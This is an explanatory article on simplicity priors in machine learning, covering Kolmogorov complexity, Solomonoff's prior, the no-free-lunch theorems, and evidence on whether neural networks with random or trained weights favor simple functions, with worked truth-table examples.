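# The simplicity prior in machine learning: whether trained models prefer simple functions, and whether simple models match the causes behind the data

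## What a simplicity prior is

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over functions, fixed before the data come in, that gives simpler functions more weight. In supervised learning, a program called the learner receives examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs and must then predict the outputs for new inputs. The true rule from inputs to outputs is the target function. Many other functions also fit any finite set of examples, so the learner has to favor some over others, and whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. A simplicity prior puts into mathematical form one old candidate for a good bias, Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well.

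The idea has drawn attention lately because of neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, point out that these networks typically have many more weights than training examples, so according to classical learning theory they should fit those examples well but predict poorly on new ones. In practice, networks often generalize well, meaning they predict accurately on new examples from the same source. A popular explanation is that they have a simplicity bias, a tendency to return simple functions whether or not anyone designed them to. Whether this explanation is good depends on what "simple" means, and most of the difficulties appear even in a very small example.

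### Eight functions that fit equally well

Three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, can occur in 2^3 = 8 combinations, or rows. A function with one yes-or-no output assigns 0 or 1 to each row, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses an example of this size, where the inputs are the temperature, color and smell of a bowl of oats and the output is whether the oats taste good.

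Suppose the learner has seen five rows. The output was 0 on 000, 010, 100 and 110, and 1 on 111. Each row rules out half of the remaining functions, which leaves 256 / 2^5 = 8 that fit the data perfectly. One of them outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. Another copies the third input, c. These two disagree on all three unseen rows (001, 011 and 101), and the other six cover the remaining ways of filling in those rows. On each unseen row, four of the eight functions output 0 and four output 1. The learner therefore cannot choose among the eight by how well they fit the data.

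The number of possible functions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Seven binary inputs give 128 truth-table rows and 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) gave several learners 64 of those rows, which leaves 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) that fit. One learner had no bias and picked uniformly at random among the functions that fit. It did no better than chance on the other 64 rows.

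### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule gives a compact way to separate what the data contribute from what the learner brings. Write f for a function and S for the training examples:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is the prior, the weight a function has before any data. P(S | f) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs if f were the true rule. P(f | S) is the posterior, the weight after the data. The remaining term, P(S), only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Where the outputs contain no noise, as in the small example, the likelihood is 1 if f matches every training example and 0 if it misses even one. Two functions that both fit therefore have the same likelihood, however contrived one of them may look, and any difference between their posteriors comes from the prior. (With noisy outputs the likelihood takes values in between, and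 degrees of fit begin to matter.)

An equal prior gives each of the 256 functions a weight of 1/256. After five rows, the eight functions that still fit have a weight of 1/8 each, and the prediction for every unseen row is fifty-fifty. A basic simplicity prior instead halves a function's weight for every operation (AND, OR or NOT) in the shortest formula that expresses it. The results for the eight remaining functions are as follows.

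| Function | On 001 | On 011 | On 101 | Operations | Posterior, equal prior | Posterior, simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 36.0% |
| a and c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| b and c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| a and b and c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| c and (a or b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| c and (a or not b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
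| c and (b or not a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| c and (a equals b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12.5% | 1.1% |

The learner can now predict the rows it has not seen, but its predictions depend on how it uses the posterior. If it picks the single most probable function, which copies c, it predicts 1 on all three rows. If it averages the predictions of all eight functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, the probability of a 1 is 67% on rows 011 and 101 but only 46% on row 001, so it predicts 0 there. Choosing the simplest function that fits and weighting functions by simplicity can therefore give different predictions from the same prior.

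### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Counting AND, OR and NOT operations was an arbitrary choice. The general notion is description length, the number of bits needed to write an object down in a stated code. If the code is the truth table, which lists the outputs for the eight rows in order, every function of three inputs takes exactly eight bits, so none is simpler than another. If the code uses formulas, some functions are simpler than others, but which ones depends on the operations allowed. The majority function outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1, and the parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of them are. Written as ANDs of inputs joined by OR, majority takes five operations and parity takes eleven, not counting NOTs. If formulas can also use "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), parity takes two operations, fewer than majority needs, so parity becomes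 the simpler function.

Kolmogorov complexity is meant to avoid special-purpose codes. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that outputs x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A million coin flips will almost certainly have a K close to a million, since there is no pattern for a program to exploit. Most strings have a K close to their own length, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that among all strings of n bits, the share that a program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of ten bits, that is about one string in 500.

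The choice of language seems to bring the arbitrariness back. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that, for every object x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in the second language gives a program in the first that produces the same output. The shortest program for an output in the first language is therefore longer than the shortest in the second by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

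The theorem leaves the size of C open. Because C does not depend on x, it becomes negligible per bit as strings get longer, but it can matter a great deal for a single string. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the difference between two fixed machines fades as the data grow, but that for any fixed sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference any size. For example, someone could design a language in which a one-bit command prints their favorite string. The truth tables in the small example are only eight bits long, so an interpreter of even a few hundred bits is far larger than any difference one would hope to measure. The theorem is therefore almost no help in deciding which of two particular short functions is simpler.

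### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the three independent founders of this theory, turned program length into a prior in 1964. He was concerned with predicting the next bit of a sequence, but the construction carries over to functions if one lets programs print truth tables. A program of length L receives the weight 2^(−L), and the prior probability of an object is the sum of the weights of all the programs that output it:

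P(x) = sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that output x

If the machine reads coin flips as its program, a given program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), and P(x) is the probability that the machine prints x. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the programs' probabilities from adding up to more than one. The shortest program that prints x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to P(x), and each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues for this construction and says it follows both Epicurus, by keeping every hypothesis consistent with the data, and Occam, by giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

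No computer can calculate this prior. Computing the sum requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can distinguish programs that run forever from programs that are only slow. K can't be computed either. Suppose a program of m bits could compute K for any string. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings until it found one whose K exceeded some number N far larger than m, and print it. That program would be a description of the string much shorter than N bits, which contradicts the string's K being greater than N.

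Running more and more programs for longer and longer gives a total that rises toward the true value of the sum. The predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such sums, and as Sterkenburg notes, a later approximation of a ratio need not be more accurate than an earlier one. Defenders of the prior answer the complaint about the choice of language by saying that different versions converge with enough data, and the complaint about computability by saying that the prior can be approximated. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they cannot rely on both replies at once, because the approximations lack this convergence. Critics also doubt that the construction gives Occam's razor any real support, which is a separate question from whether it is well defined.

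### What experimenters measure instead

Testing whether a trained network is simple therefore requires a stand-in for K. For short strings, K can be estimated fairly closely. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues went through the roughly 25 trillion Turing machines (idealized minimal computers) with five states and two symbols, and estimated each string's complexity from how often the machines produced it. Their estimates cover every binary string shorter than 12 bits, including the 8-bit truth tables of three-input functions. The approach is infeasible for the 128-bit truth tables of seven-input functions, so researchers use measures that are easier to compute.

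The most common complexity measure in this literature is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a 1976 compression method. It reads the truth table from left to right and cuts it into words, starting a new word whenever the current stretch is no longer a copy of something earlier. A repetitive string therefore yields few words. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the number of words over a forward and a backward reading and multiply the average by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. They also use the entropy of the outputs, which depends only on the proportion of ones; the number of operations in a minimized logical formula; and measures of smoothness, such as how often the output flips when one input changes. Other researchers have used the norm of the weights (roughly, how large they are overall) or the number of parameters.

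A function that copies c and a function that outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1 both fit the five rows above. Their truth tables are 01010101 and 00000001, and a reader can score them by hand.

| Measure | Copy c | All three inputs are 1 | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the shortest formula | 0 | 2 | Copy c |
| Smallest weight norm, one threshold unit | 2 | 3.46 | Copy c |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 9 | 7.5 | All three |
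| Entropy of the outputs | 1 | 0.54 | All three |
| Share of single-input changes that flip the output | 1/3 | 1/4 | All three |
| Parameters in that threshold unit | 4 | 4 | Tie |

(A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant and outputs 1 if the total is positive. The norms are for the smallest weights, excluding the constant, that keep the total at least 1 away from zero on every row.) A learner with a strict preference for short formulas or small weights would pick the copy rule, and one with a strict preference for smooth or compressible functions would pick the other. Their predictions would differ on all three unseen rows, yet either preference could reasonably be called Occam's razor. The number of parameters does not separate the two functions, because it is a property of the network, not of the function it computes.

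Some of this is an artifact of using such short strings. A Lempel-Ziv score of 9 can't be the description length of a string that can be written out in eight bits. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) rescales the scores because, for short random strings, they are often much larger than the length of the string itself. The score also depends on the order of the rows. Copying b is the same kind of rule as copying c, but its table, 00110011, scores 12. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this effect negligible for simple orderings, which is more plausible for their 128-bit tables than for eight-bit ones.

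Compression scores have a more serious flaw that remains at large sizes. Pseudo-random number generators are short programs whose output looks patternless. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) notes that these outputs have low K by construction, but compression methods rate them as complex. A low compression score can therefore establish that a function is simple, but a high score shows only that the compressor found no pattern.

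Broad statistical trends are unlikely to depend on the choice of complexity measure. On samples of functions from a small network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures all correlate, though they differ in which regularities they pick up. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give results similar to Lempel-Ziv. But a claim that one particular function is simpler than another may well depend on the measure, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real problems.

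### No free lunch

Even with an agreed measure, nothing so far gives a reason to expect simple functions to predict better. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that logic alone cannot provide one. In the small example, suppose the learner picks any of the eight surviving functions, by any method. Of the eight possible targets, one matches all three of its predictions on the unseen rows, three match two, three match one, and one matches none. If the eight targets are equally likely, the average error on those rows is exactly one half. The general theorem covers every learner and every training set that omits some inputs. Averaged uniformly over all possible targets, the expected error on unseen inputs is the same for all learners (1/2 for yes-or-no outputs), so a learner that always preferred the most complicated function would do as well as one that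 preferred the simplest.

Researchers dispute what this means for real learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform average assumes the conclusion, because treating all targets as equally likely means assuming that seen rows carry no information about unseen ones, which makes learning impossible. They defend a weaker statement that needs no average, which is that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. For learners that predict a sequence bit by bit, Sterkenburg gives a short construction that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It starts with any computable predictor and, at each step, makes the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor keeps failing on the resulting sequence, but a fairly simple program can generate that sequence by running the predictor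 and doing the opposite, so another predictor could get every bit right.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and never recommended it as a description of the world. His more lasting point is that a learner's accuracy depends on how well its assumptions match the distribution of targets it meets. Pointing out that this distribution is surely not uniform does not justify a method, since a non-uniform distribution could just as easily favor a rival. To defend a method, one has to argue for a distribution on which it does well. Wolpert lists a preference for low algorithmic complexity among the biases that scientists still debate.

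The two positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Both imply that no learner can succeed on every problem from data alone, so there can be no proof that a preference for simplicity leads to good predictions whatever the target. Both also allow that the preference may work well on the problems people care about. Goldblum and colleagues argue that it does, because real datasets are highly compressible while nearly all the datasets in Wolpert's uniform average are not. That is an empirical claim, so it needs to be supported by observation rather than a theorem.

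### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that neural networks work because they prefer simple functions combines claims that require different tests. One claim is that trained models prefer simple functions, which can be measured. For example, one could train a network many times on the five rows above and count how often it ends up copying c, though copying c is simple by some measures and not by others.

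A preference for short formulas can lead to wrong predictions. If the target is "all three inputs are 1", a network that copies c is consistent with that preference but gets every unseen row wrong. To test whether the preference causes good predictions, one would have to vary it while keeping the training data fixed, and also check how much the data alone would determine. For instance, if the training set contains all eight rows, any learner that fits them is right, whatever its bias.

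A simple model can predict accurately without matching the causal process that generated the data. Suppose that copying c gives the right output on all eight rows. This may be because c produces the output, or because some fourth factor produces both. In either case, copying c would perfectly predict the output for new examples from the same source. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to change c directly and see whether the output changed.

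## Which functions random weights produce

A neural network's weights determine which function it computes, and the mapping from weights to functions is called the parameter-function map. Many weight settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so random weights produce some functions much more often. These frequencies don't depend on any data, so they form a prior. Measuring them shows which functions the network's design makes more likely before training.

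A single threshold unit with two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁a + w₂b + w₀ is greater than zero. If w₁, w₂ and w₀ are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the possible weights fill a cube, and each function's probability is the share of the cube's volume that produces it. These probabilities are far from equal. If they were equal, each of the 16 functions of two inputs would have a probability of 6.25%.

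| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.1% |
| Always 1 | 27.1% |
| Copy a (the same for copy b, not a, not b) | 4.2% |
| a or b | 4.2% |
| a and b | 2.1% |
| Exactly one of a and b | 0% |

More than half of the random draws of weights produce a function that ignores both inputs. No choice of weights lets the unit compute "exactly one of a and b". OR comes up twice as often as AND, although their formulas are equally long. This difference arises because the inputs are coded as 0 and 1, and it disappears if they are coded as −1 and 1. So even in this small case, simplicity only partly determines how often a function comes up.

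### The experiment with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network that can compute almost any function of seven yes-or-no inputs. It had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 40 ReLUs each. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For each draw, the researchers recorded the network's truth table, a string of 128 bits. They made up to 10^10 draws and counted how often each string appeared. They plotted the frequencies against Lempel-Ziv complexity, using a sample of 10^8 draws.

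In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly. If all 2^128 possible strings (about 3.4 × 10^38) were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as could be measured with that sample size. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and other complexity measures, such as formula size and smoothness, gave a similar pattern. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

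When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

This formula has no adjustable parameters, since 2^128 is the number of functions. It gives the most frequent function a probability of about 1.1% and, if it holds for the whole list, the rarest one about 3 × 10^−41. The estimate that the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude comes from these two values. Ten billion draws can only measure probabilities down to about 10^−10, so roughly thirty of those orders are extrapolation.

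### The upper bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of program length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound comes from a coding argument. Suppose a short program can describe the network and how its weights are drawn. That program could go through all the weight settings on a finite grid, compute each function's probability, and assign shorter codewords to more probable functions. Standard coding methods give a function with probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, or about ten bits for a probability of 1 in 1,000. The program and the codeword together describe the function, so K(f) cannot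 be much larger than log₂(1/P), which means that a function that comes up often must have a short description.

The bound requires the map to have a much shorter description than the functions do. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this condition met, but the truth tables here have only 128 bits, and a program that specifies the network could easily be longer. At this size, it seems safer to treat the bound as a formula that fits the measurements than as a guarantee.

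The bound also doesn't show that a bias exists, since a map that made every function equally likely would satisfy it too. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theory predicts what form a bias would take, and the evidence that one exists comes from the experiment.

The bound implies that any function random weights produce often must be simple, but a simple function may still be rare. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, gives every simple object a high probability.

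The same researchers also tested a larger, four-layer convolutional network (a design for images). They took 1,000 pictures from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and drew 250 sets of weights, each of which gave every picture a label. Counting how often each labeling recurs is impractical at that size, so they estimated the labelings' probabilities with an approximation for very wide networks. The more probable labelings were simpler, in the sense that the boundaries between labels ran less densely through the inputs.

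### Why a typical draw need not be simple

Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, so an upper bound on each function's probability does not show that a random draw is usually simple. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. A draw is then as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 5, even though each function of complexity 5 is 2^115 times as likely as each function of complexity 120.

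The table below assumes exactly 2^K functions at each complexity level K from 1 to 128, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−aK). Under these assumptions, a small increase in a near 1 can shift most of the total probability from complex functions to simple ones.

| Value of a | Share of draws with complexity 64 or less |
|---|---|
| 0 (all functions equally likely) | about 1 in 2 × 10^19 |
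| 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 98.8% |

At a = 0.9, any given simple function is still much more likely than any given complex one, but almost every draw is complex. To predict what a typical draw looks like, we therefore need to know how fast probability falls with complexity, not just that it falls.

The Zipf fit implies a similar balance. For any r, the functions between rank r and rank 2r have a combined probability of 1/128, so about half of all draws fall outside the top 2^64 functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues removed functions that came up only once from their plot of frequency against complexity, because a single appearance gives little information about a function's true probability. The fit implies that this removes most of the draws, since functions that come up at least twice in a sample of 10^8 would account for only about one draw in six.

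*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports the total probability of the functions at each level of complexity. The network had ten layers of tanh units, whose output levels off when their summed input is strongly positive or strongly negative. With weights of moderate size, the distribution over Lempel-Ziv complexity was nearly flat, as the cancellation predicts. With weights eight times as large, most of the functions drawn were complex, although Mingard estimates that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Picking functions uniformly at random gave complex ones almost every time.

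A distribution that is flat across complexity levels can still be a useful prior. Suppose someone keeps drawing weights until the network matches 64 of the 128 rows, and the target function has complexity 20. If each of the 128 complexity levels has the same total probability, the target has a probability of 2^(−20) / 128, or 2^(−27). Functions unrelated to the target that match all 64 rows have a combined probability of about 2^(−64), so the target is about 2^37 times as likely as they are. If every function were equally likely, the target would have a probability of only 2^(−128), and those unrelated functions together would be about 2^64 times as likely as the target. The counting objection is therefore right about a typical draw, but a preference that looks weak before the data can still be decisive afterward. These calculations leave out functions that closely resemble the target, and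 they assume repeated drawing, which ordinary training may or may not resemble.

### How sensitive typical draws are

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a result about typical draws themselves. Their measure of simplicity is how many input bits have to change before the output changes. For very wide ReLU networks with n yes-or-no inputs, the nearest input with a different output is on average at least this many bits away, when n is large:

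√(n / (2π ln n))

If randomly chosen input bits are flipped one after another, the average number of flips needed to change a random network's output grows in proportion to n, the number of input bits. In simulations, it was about n/3. With 1,000 input bits, the nearest input with a different output is about five flips away, while random flipping takes about 330 flips on average to change the output. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, the corresponding numbers are one and two, whatever the value of n.

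The difference arises because a wide random network gives similar inputs nearly the same output. Before the final threshold turns it into a 0 or 1, the output behaves like a Gaussian process, so its values on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Flipping one of the n input bits changes the output by a random amount whose variance is at most 4/n times the variance of the output itself. If successive changes were independent, it would take about n/4 flips to change the output by as much as its own size, which is roughly enough to reverse its sign. De Palma and colleagues offer this as an informal argument, and their proof does not assume independence.

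Low sensitivity is a narrower property than having a short program. A short program can compute the parity of n bits, so parity has low Kolmogorov complexity, but flipping any one bit changes the answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of drawing parity is exponentially small in n. The upper bound allows a simple function to be this rare. That random networks favor simple functions therefore doesn't mean that they favor functions with low Kolmogorov complexity.

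The proof also covers other activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's total into its output. The distances grow with n in the same way, but with tanh units the constant factor can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. A deep tanh network with a realistic number of inputs may therefore be much more sensitive than a ReLU network of the same shape.

### Components that raise or lower complexity

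The contrast between ReLU and tanh is part of a wider pattern. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many network designs with random weights and found that each has a preferred level of complexity, which need not be low. They mostly used small networks with two continuous inputs, so that they could evaluate each network on a grid of points and display its function as a grayscale image. They measured complexity in three ways:

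- **Fourier frequency.** They wrote the function as a sum of waves and calculated the average frequency, giving stronger waves more weight. A smooth image scores low, and one that looks like static scores high.
- **Polynomial order.** They did the same with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- **Compressibility.** They applied Lempel-Ziv compression to the list of outputs and recorded the size of the dictionary it built.

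The three scores correlated closely. The main effects were as follows.

| Component | What it does | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Replaces negative totals with zero | Low at any depth or weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Bends the total into a curve | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connection | Adds a layer's input to its output | Lowers it, regardless of depth |
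| Layer normalization | Rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplicative gate | Multiplies one internal signal by another | Raises it |
| Greater width | Adds units to each layer | None |

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output or leaves it at zero, so larger weights mostly stretch a ReLU network's output without changing its shape. In a tanh network, large weights push the units toward abrupt steps, and stacking layers of steps produces jagged functions. Mingard reports that weight size matters a great deal for tanh networks but barely matters for ReLU networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the distribution of the weights hardly mattered, probably because their Boolean network used ReLUs.

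Teney and colleagues showed that a network can lack a preference for simple functions by building one whose weights directly set the strengths and offsets of waves at fixed frequencies. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the resulting image looks like white noise. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless. They suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization became popular partly because they favor simple functions, which suit real data. The usual explanation is that these components make training numerically easier. Both explanations could be true, and experiments on random weights cannot show why the components became popular.

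Teney and colleagues report in *Neural Redshift* that virtually all random ReLU networks had low complexity. This need not conflict with the nearly flat distribution in the Boolean experiments, because the two findings use different scales. Neighboring points on a fine grid over two continuous inputs are close together, so a smooth function gives them similar values. Seven yes-or-no inputs have no such intermediate points. A low average frequency is also not a number of bits, so it can't be compared with the 2^K functions at each complexity level. The results are good evidence about how network designs compare with one another, but they don't resolve the counting objection for truth tables.

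Teney and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers, the design behind today's large language models. They used an untrained copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new weights, started from one random token (a word or part of a word), and repeatedly added the token the network scored highest until the sequence had 100 tokens. The default design produced fairly compressible sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU lowered their complexity, while tanh and sine raised it. With Gaussian activations, complexity started low but rose above that of most others as the internal signals grew larger. The differences were larger in deeper networks.

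These effects largely match those in the small networks, which supports the view that transformers inherit the preference from their parts. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, involves multiplication and so should raise complexity, while layer normalization and residual connections should lower it. The absolute level of complexity is harder to interpret because the test measures only one output sequence per network, not its whole function, and always choosing the highest-scoring token may itself encourage repetition. Comparisons between designs are more reliable because the procedure was the same for each. Teney and colleagues could not explain some irregularities in the curves for tanh and sine.

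They also caution that a complexity score misses much of what distinguishes network designs. For example, networks with different activation functions produce images with visibly different textures, and none of the three measures captures that difference.

### Weight norm and description length

The frequency of a function depends on how many weight settings produce it. Another approach is to find the setting with the smallest weight norm among those that produce the function. Weight decay, a common training method, penalizes large weights, so it would act as a preference for simplicity if small weights corresponded to short descriptions.

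Mingard's thesis describes a restricted network in which the size of the weights corresponds exactly to the length of a logical formula. The network has one hidden layer, and each weight into that layer is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one combination of conditions, such as "a is 1 and b is 0", and the output is 1 if any unit is active. (A final switch can reverse all the outputs.) The network is thus a logical formula made of ANDs joined by ORs, and each nonzero first-layer weight is one mention of an input in the formula. The smallest sum of squared first-layer weights that can produce a function therefore equals the length of its shortest formula of this type, counted in mentions of inputs.

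On this measure, copying c has a complexity of 1 and "all three inputs are 1" has a complexity of 3. Parity of three inputs has a complexity of 12, and parity of k inputs has a complexity of k × 2^(k−1). Parity's complexity is high here because the network's design imposes a language without "exclusive or". The definition of description length leaves the choice of language arbitrary, but here the architecture determines it.

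Mingard also drew random weights for the version with four inputs. In 10^8 draws, all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions came up, with the constant functions the most frequent. Probability tended to fall as formula length grew, but parity functions came up less often than other functions with equally long formulas. For large numbers of inputs, Mingard derived different rates of decline for different families of functions. So even in a network where smallest norm and formula length are the same, formula length alone does not determine how often a function comes up, because frequency depends on all the weight settings that produce the function, not just the one with the smallest norm.

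A much more general claim appears in Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and have a workspace that grows at each step. This allows them to run any program, which a network with a fixed number of steps and limited memory cannot do. The weights have constant precision, meaning that they are multiples of some fixed step size and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights that computes f, with weights measured in those steps. Then, as K(f) grows without limit, the ratio of the two sides of this formula approaches 1:

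N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

(The theorem also holds for sums of other powers of the weights, as long as the power is at least 1.)

In one direction, the proof turns a network with N nonzero weights into a program by listing those weights. Each value takes a constant number of bits and each position takes about log₂ N, so the program has about N log₂ N bits, and K(f) cannot be much larger than that. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of the nonzero weights within a large matrix that is mostly zeros. The position of each nonzero weight can encode about log₂ K bits. A comparatively small circuit reads the matrix and runs the program.

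The equivalence is only asymptotic, and it converges slowly. For a function with a complexity K of a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's construction needs roughly 375,000 nonzero weights. A better construction might need fewer. Because K depends on the choice of programming language, the theorem doesn't determine which of two particular functions has the smaller norm.

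Musat concludes that weight decay, with the right penalty strength for the task, would compress the data about as well as choosing the most probable function under a prior of 2^(−K). The theorem applies only to networks that can run arbitrary programs, and only to the best possible solution to the training problem. Musat does not prove that training finds that solution. The work is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct the proofs, so independent checking is more important than usual.

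Musat also asked whether random weights would favor short programs in these networks, and the answer so far is partly negative. Suppose someone draws every weight independently from the same distribution, for larger and larger networks. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output.

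Assigning probabilities to functions directly by their norm does not work either. If a function's weight falls exponentially with N(f), it falls exponentially only in K / log₂ K, while the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K. The weights then sum to infinity, however steep the exponential, so they cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Musat leaves open whether random networks with large norms might still give a sensible distribution over programs. For now, the evidence that random weights favor simple functions comes mainly from networks that do not loop.

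## What training adds to the preference

Random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Gradient descent, which trains the network, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network fits the training examples. It may end up at whichever well-fitting functions occupy the most weight space, or it may add a bias of its own.

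### Smallest norm and fewest weights

A model with two weights and one training example is enough to show how training can create a preference. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the correct output is 5. The model fits perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With a squared-error loss, every step of gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2, because w₂ affects the output twice as much as w₁. If both start at zero, w₂ is always twice w₁, and training ends at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm, √5 or about 2.24. The solution (5, 0) has a norm of 5, but it uses only one weight. Which solution is simpler depends on whether simplicity means the smallest norm or the fewest nonzero weights. The two solutions also make different predictions for new examples. With inputs 1 and 0, (1, 2) predicts 1 and (5, 0) predicts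 5.

The loss does not reward a small norm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) uses the term implicit bias for preferences that come from gradient-based training itself. In this model, gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting point, so the preference depends on where it starts. From (4, 0), it would end at (4.2, 0.4).

The solution that training reaches also depends on how the weights enter the model. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are the squares of two trainable numbers, u₁ and u₂, so that the output is u₁² + 2u₂². Each u then grows at a rate proportional to its size, and the constant of proportionality is twice as large for u₂ as for u₁. If both start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, training ends at about w₁ = 0.016 and w₂ = 2.49, close to the one-weight solution (0, 2.5). The data, loss and training method are unchanged, but training now favors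 few nonzero weights over a small norm.

*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several similar results for larger models, all proved in special cases. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent tends toward small weights. With a logistic loss, which is common in classification, it tends toward large margins, so the training examples lie far from the boundary between classes. In networks without nonlinear units, it tends toward low-rank matrices, which combine only a few independent patterns. These are all kinds of simplicity, but they are different from program length.

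### The order in which networks learn

Experiments from 2017 to 2019 found that networks typically learn slowly varying, low-frequency patterns before rapidly varying ones, and simple patterns before they memorize noise such as random labels. The functions they compute also become more complex during training, often in stages.

The frequency effect arises because a training step that raises a network's output for one input also raises it for nearby inputs. If nearby inputs have similar targets, the steps for different examples reinforce one another, but if the targets alternate between high and low, the steps mostly cancel. In very wide networks, which train almost like linear models, the error in each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate. A pattern with a rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as long to learn equally well. Random labels vary even among nearby inputs, so networks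 learn them slowly too.

Stages can arise when a model multiplies its weights together. Take the squared model again, but let it learn two separate quantities, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1. With very small steps, each of them follows

dw/dt = 4w(s − w)

where s is the value to be learned. Growth is slow while w is near zero, then speeds up, and then levels off. If both start at 0.0001, w₂ is still below 0.5% of its final value when w₁ has reached 99%. Without the squares, both would reach 99% at the same time.

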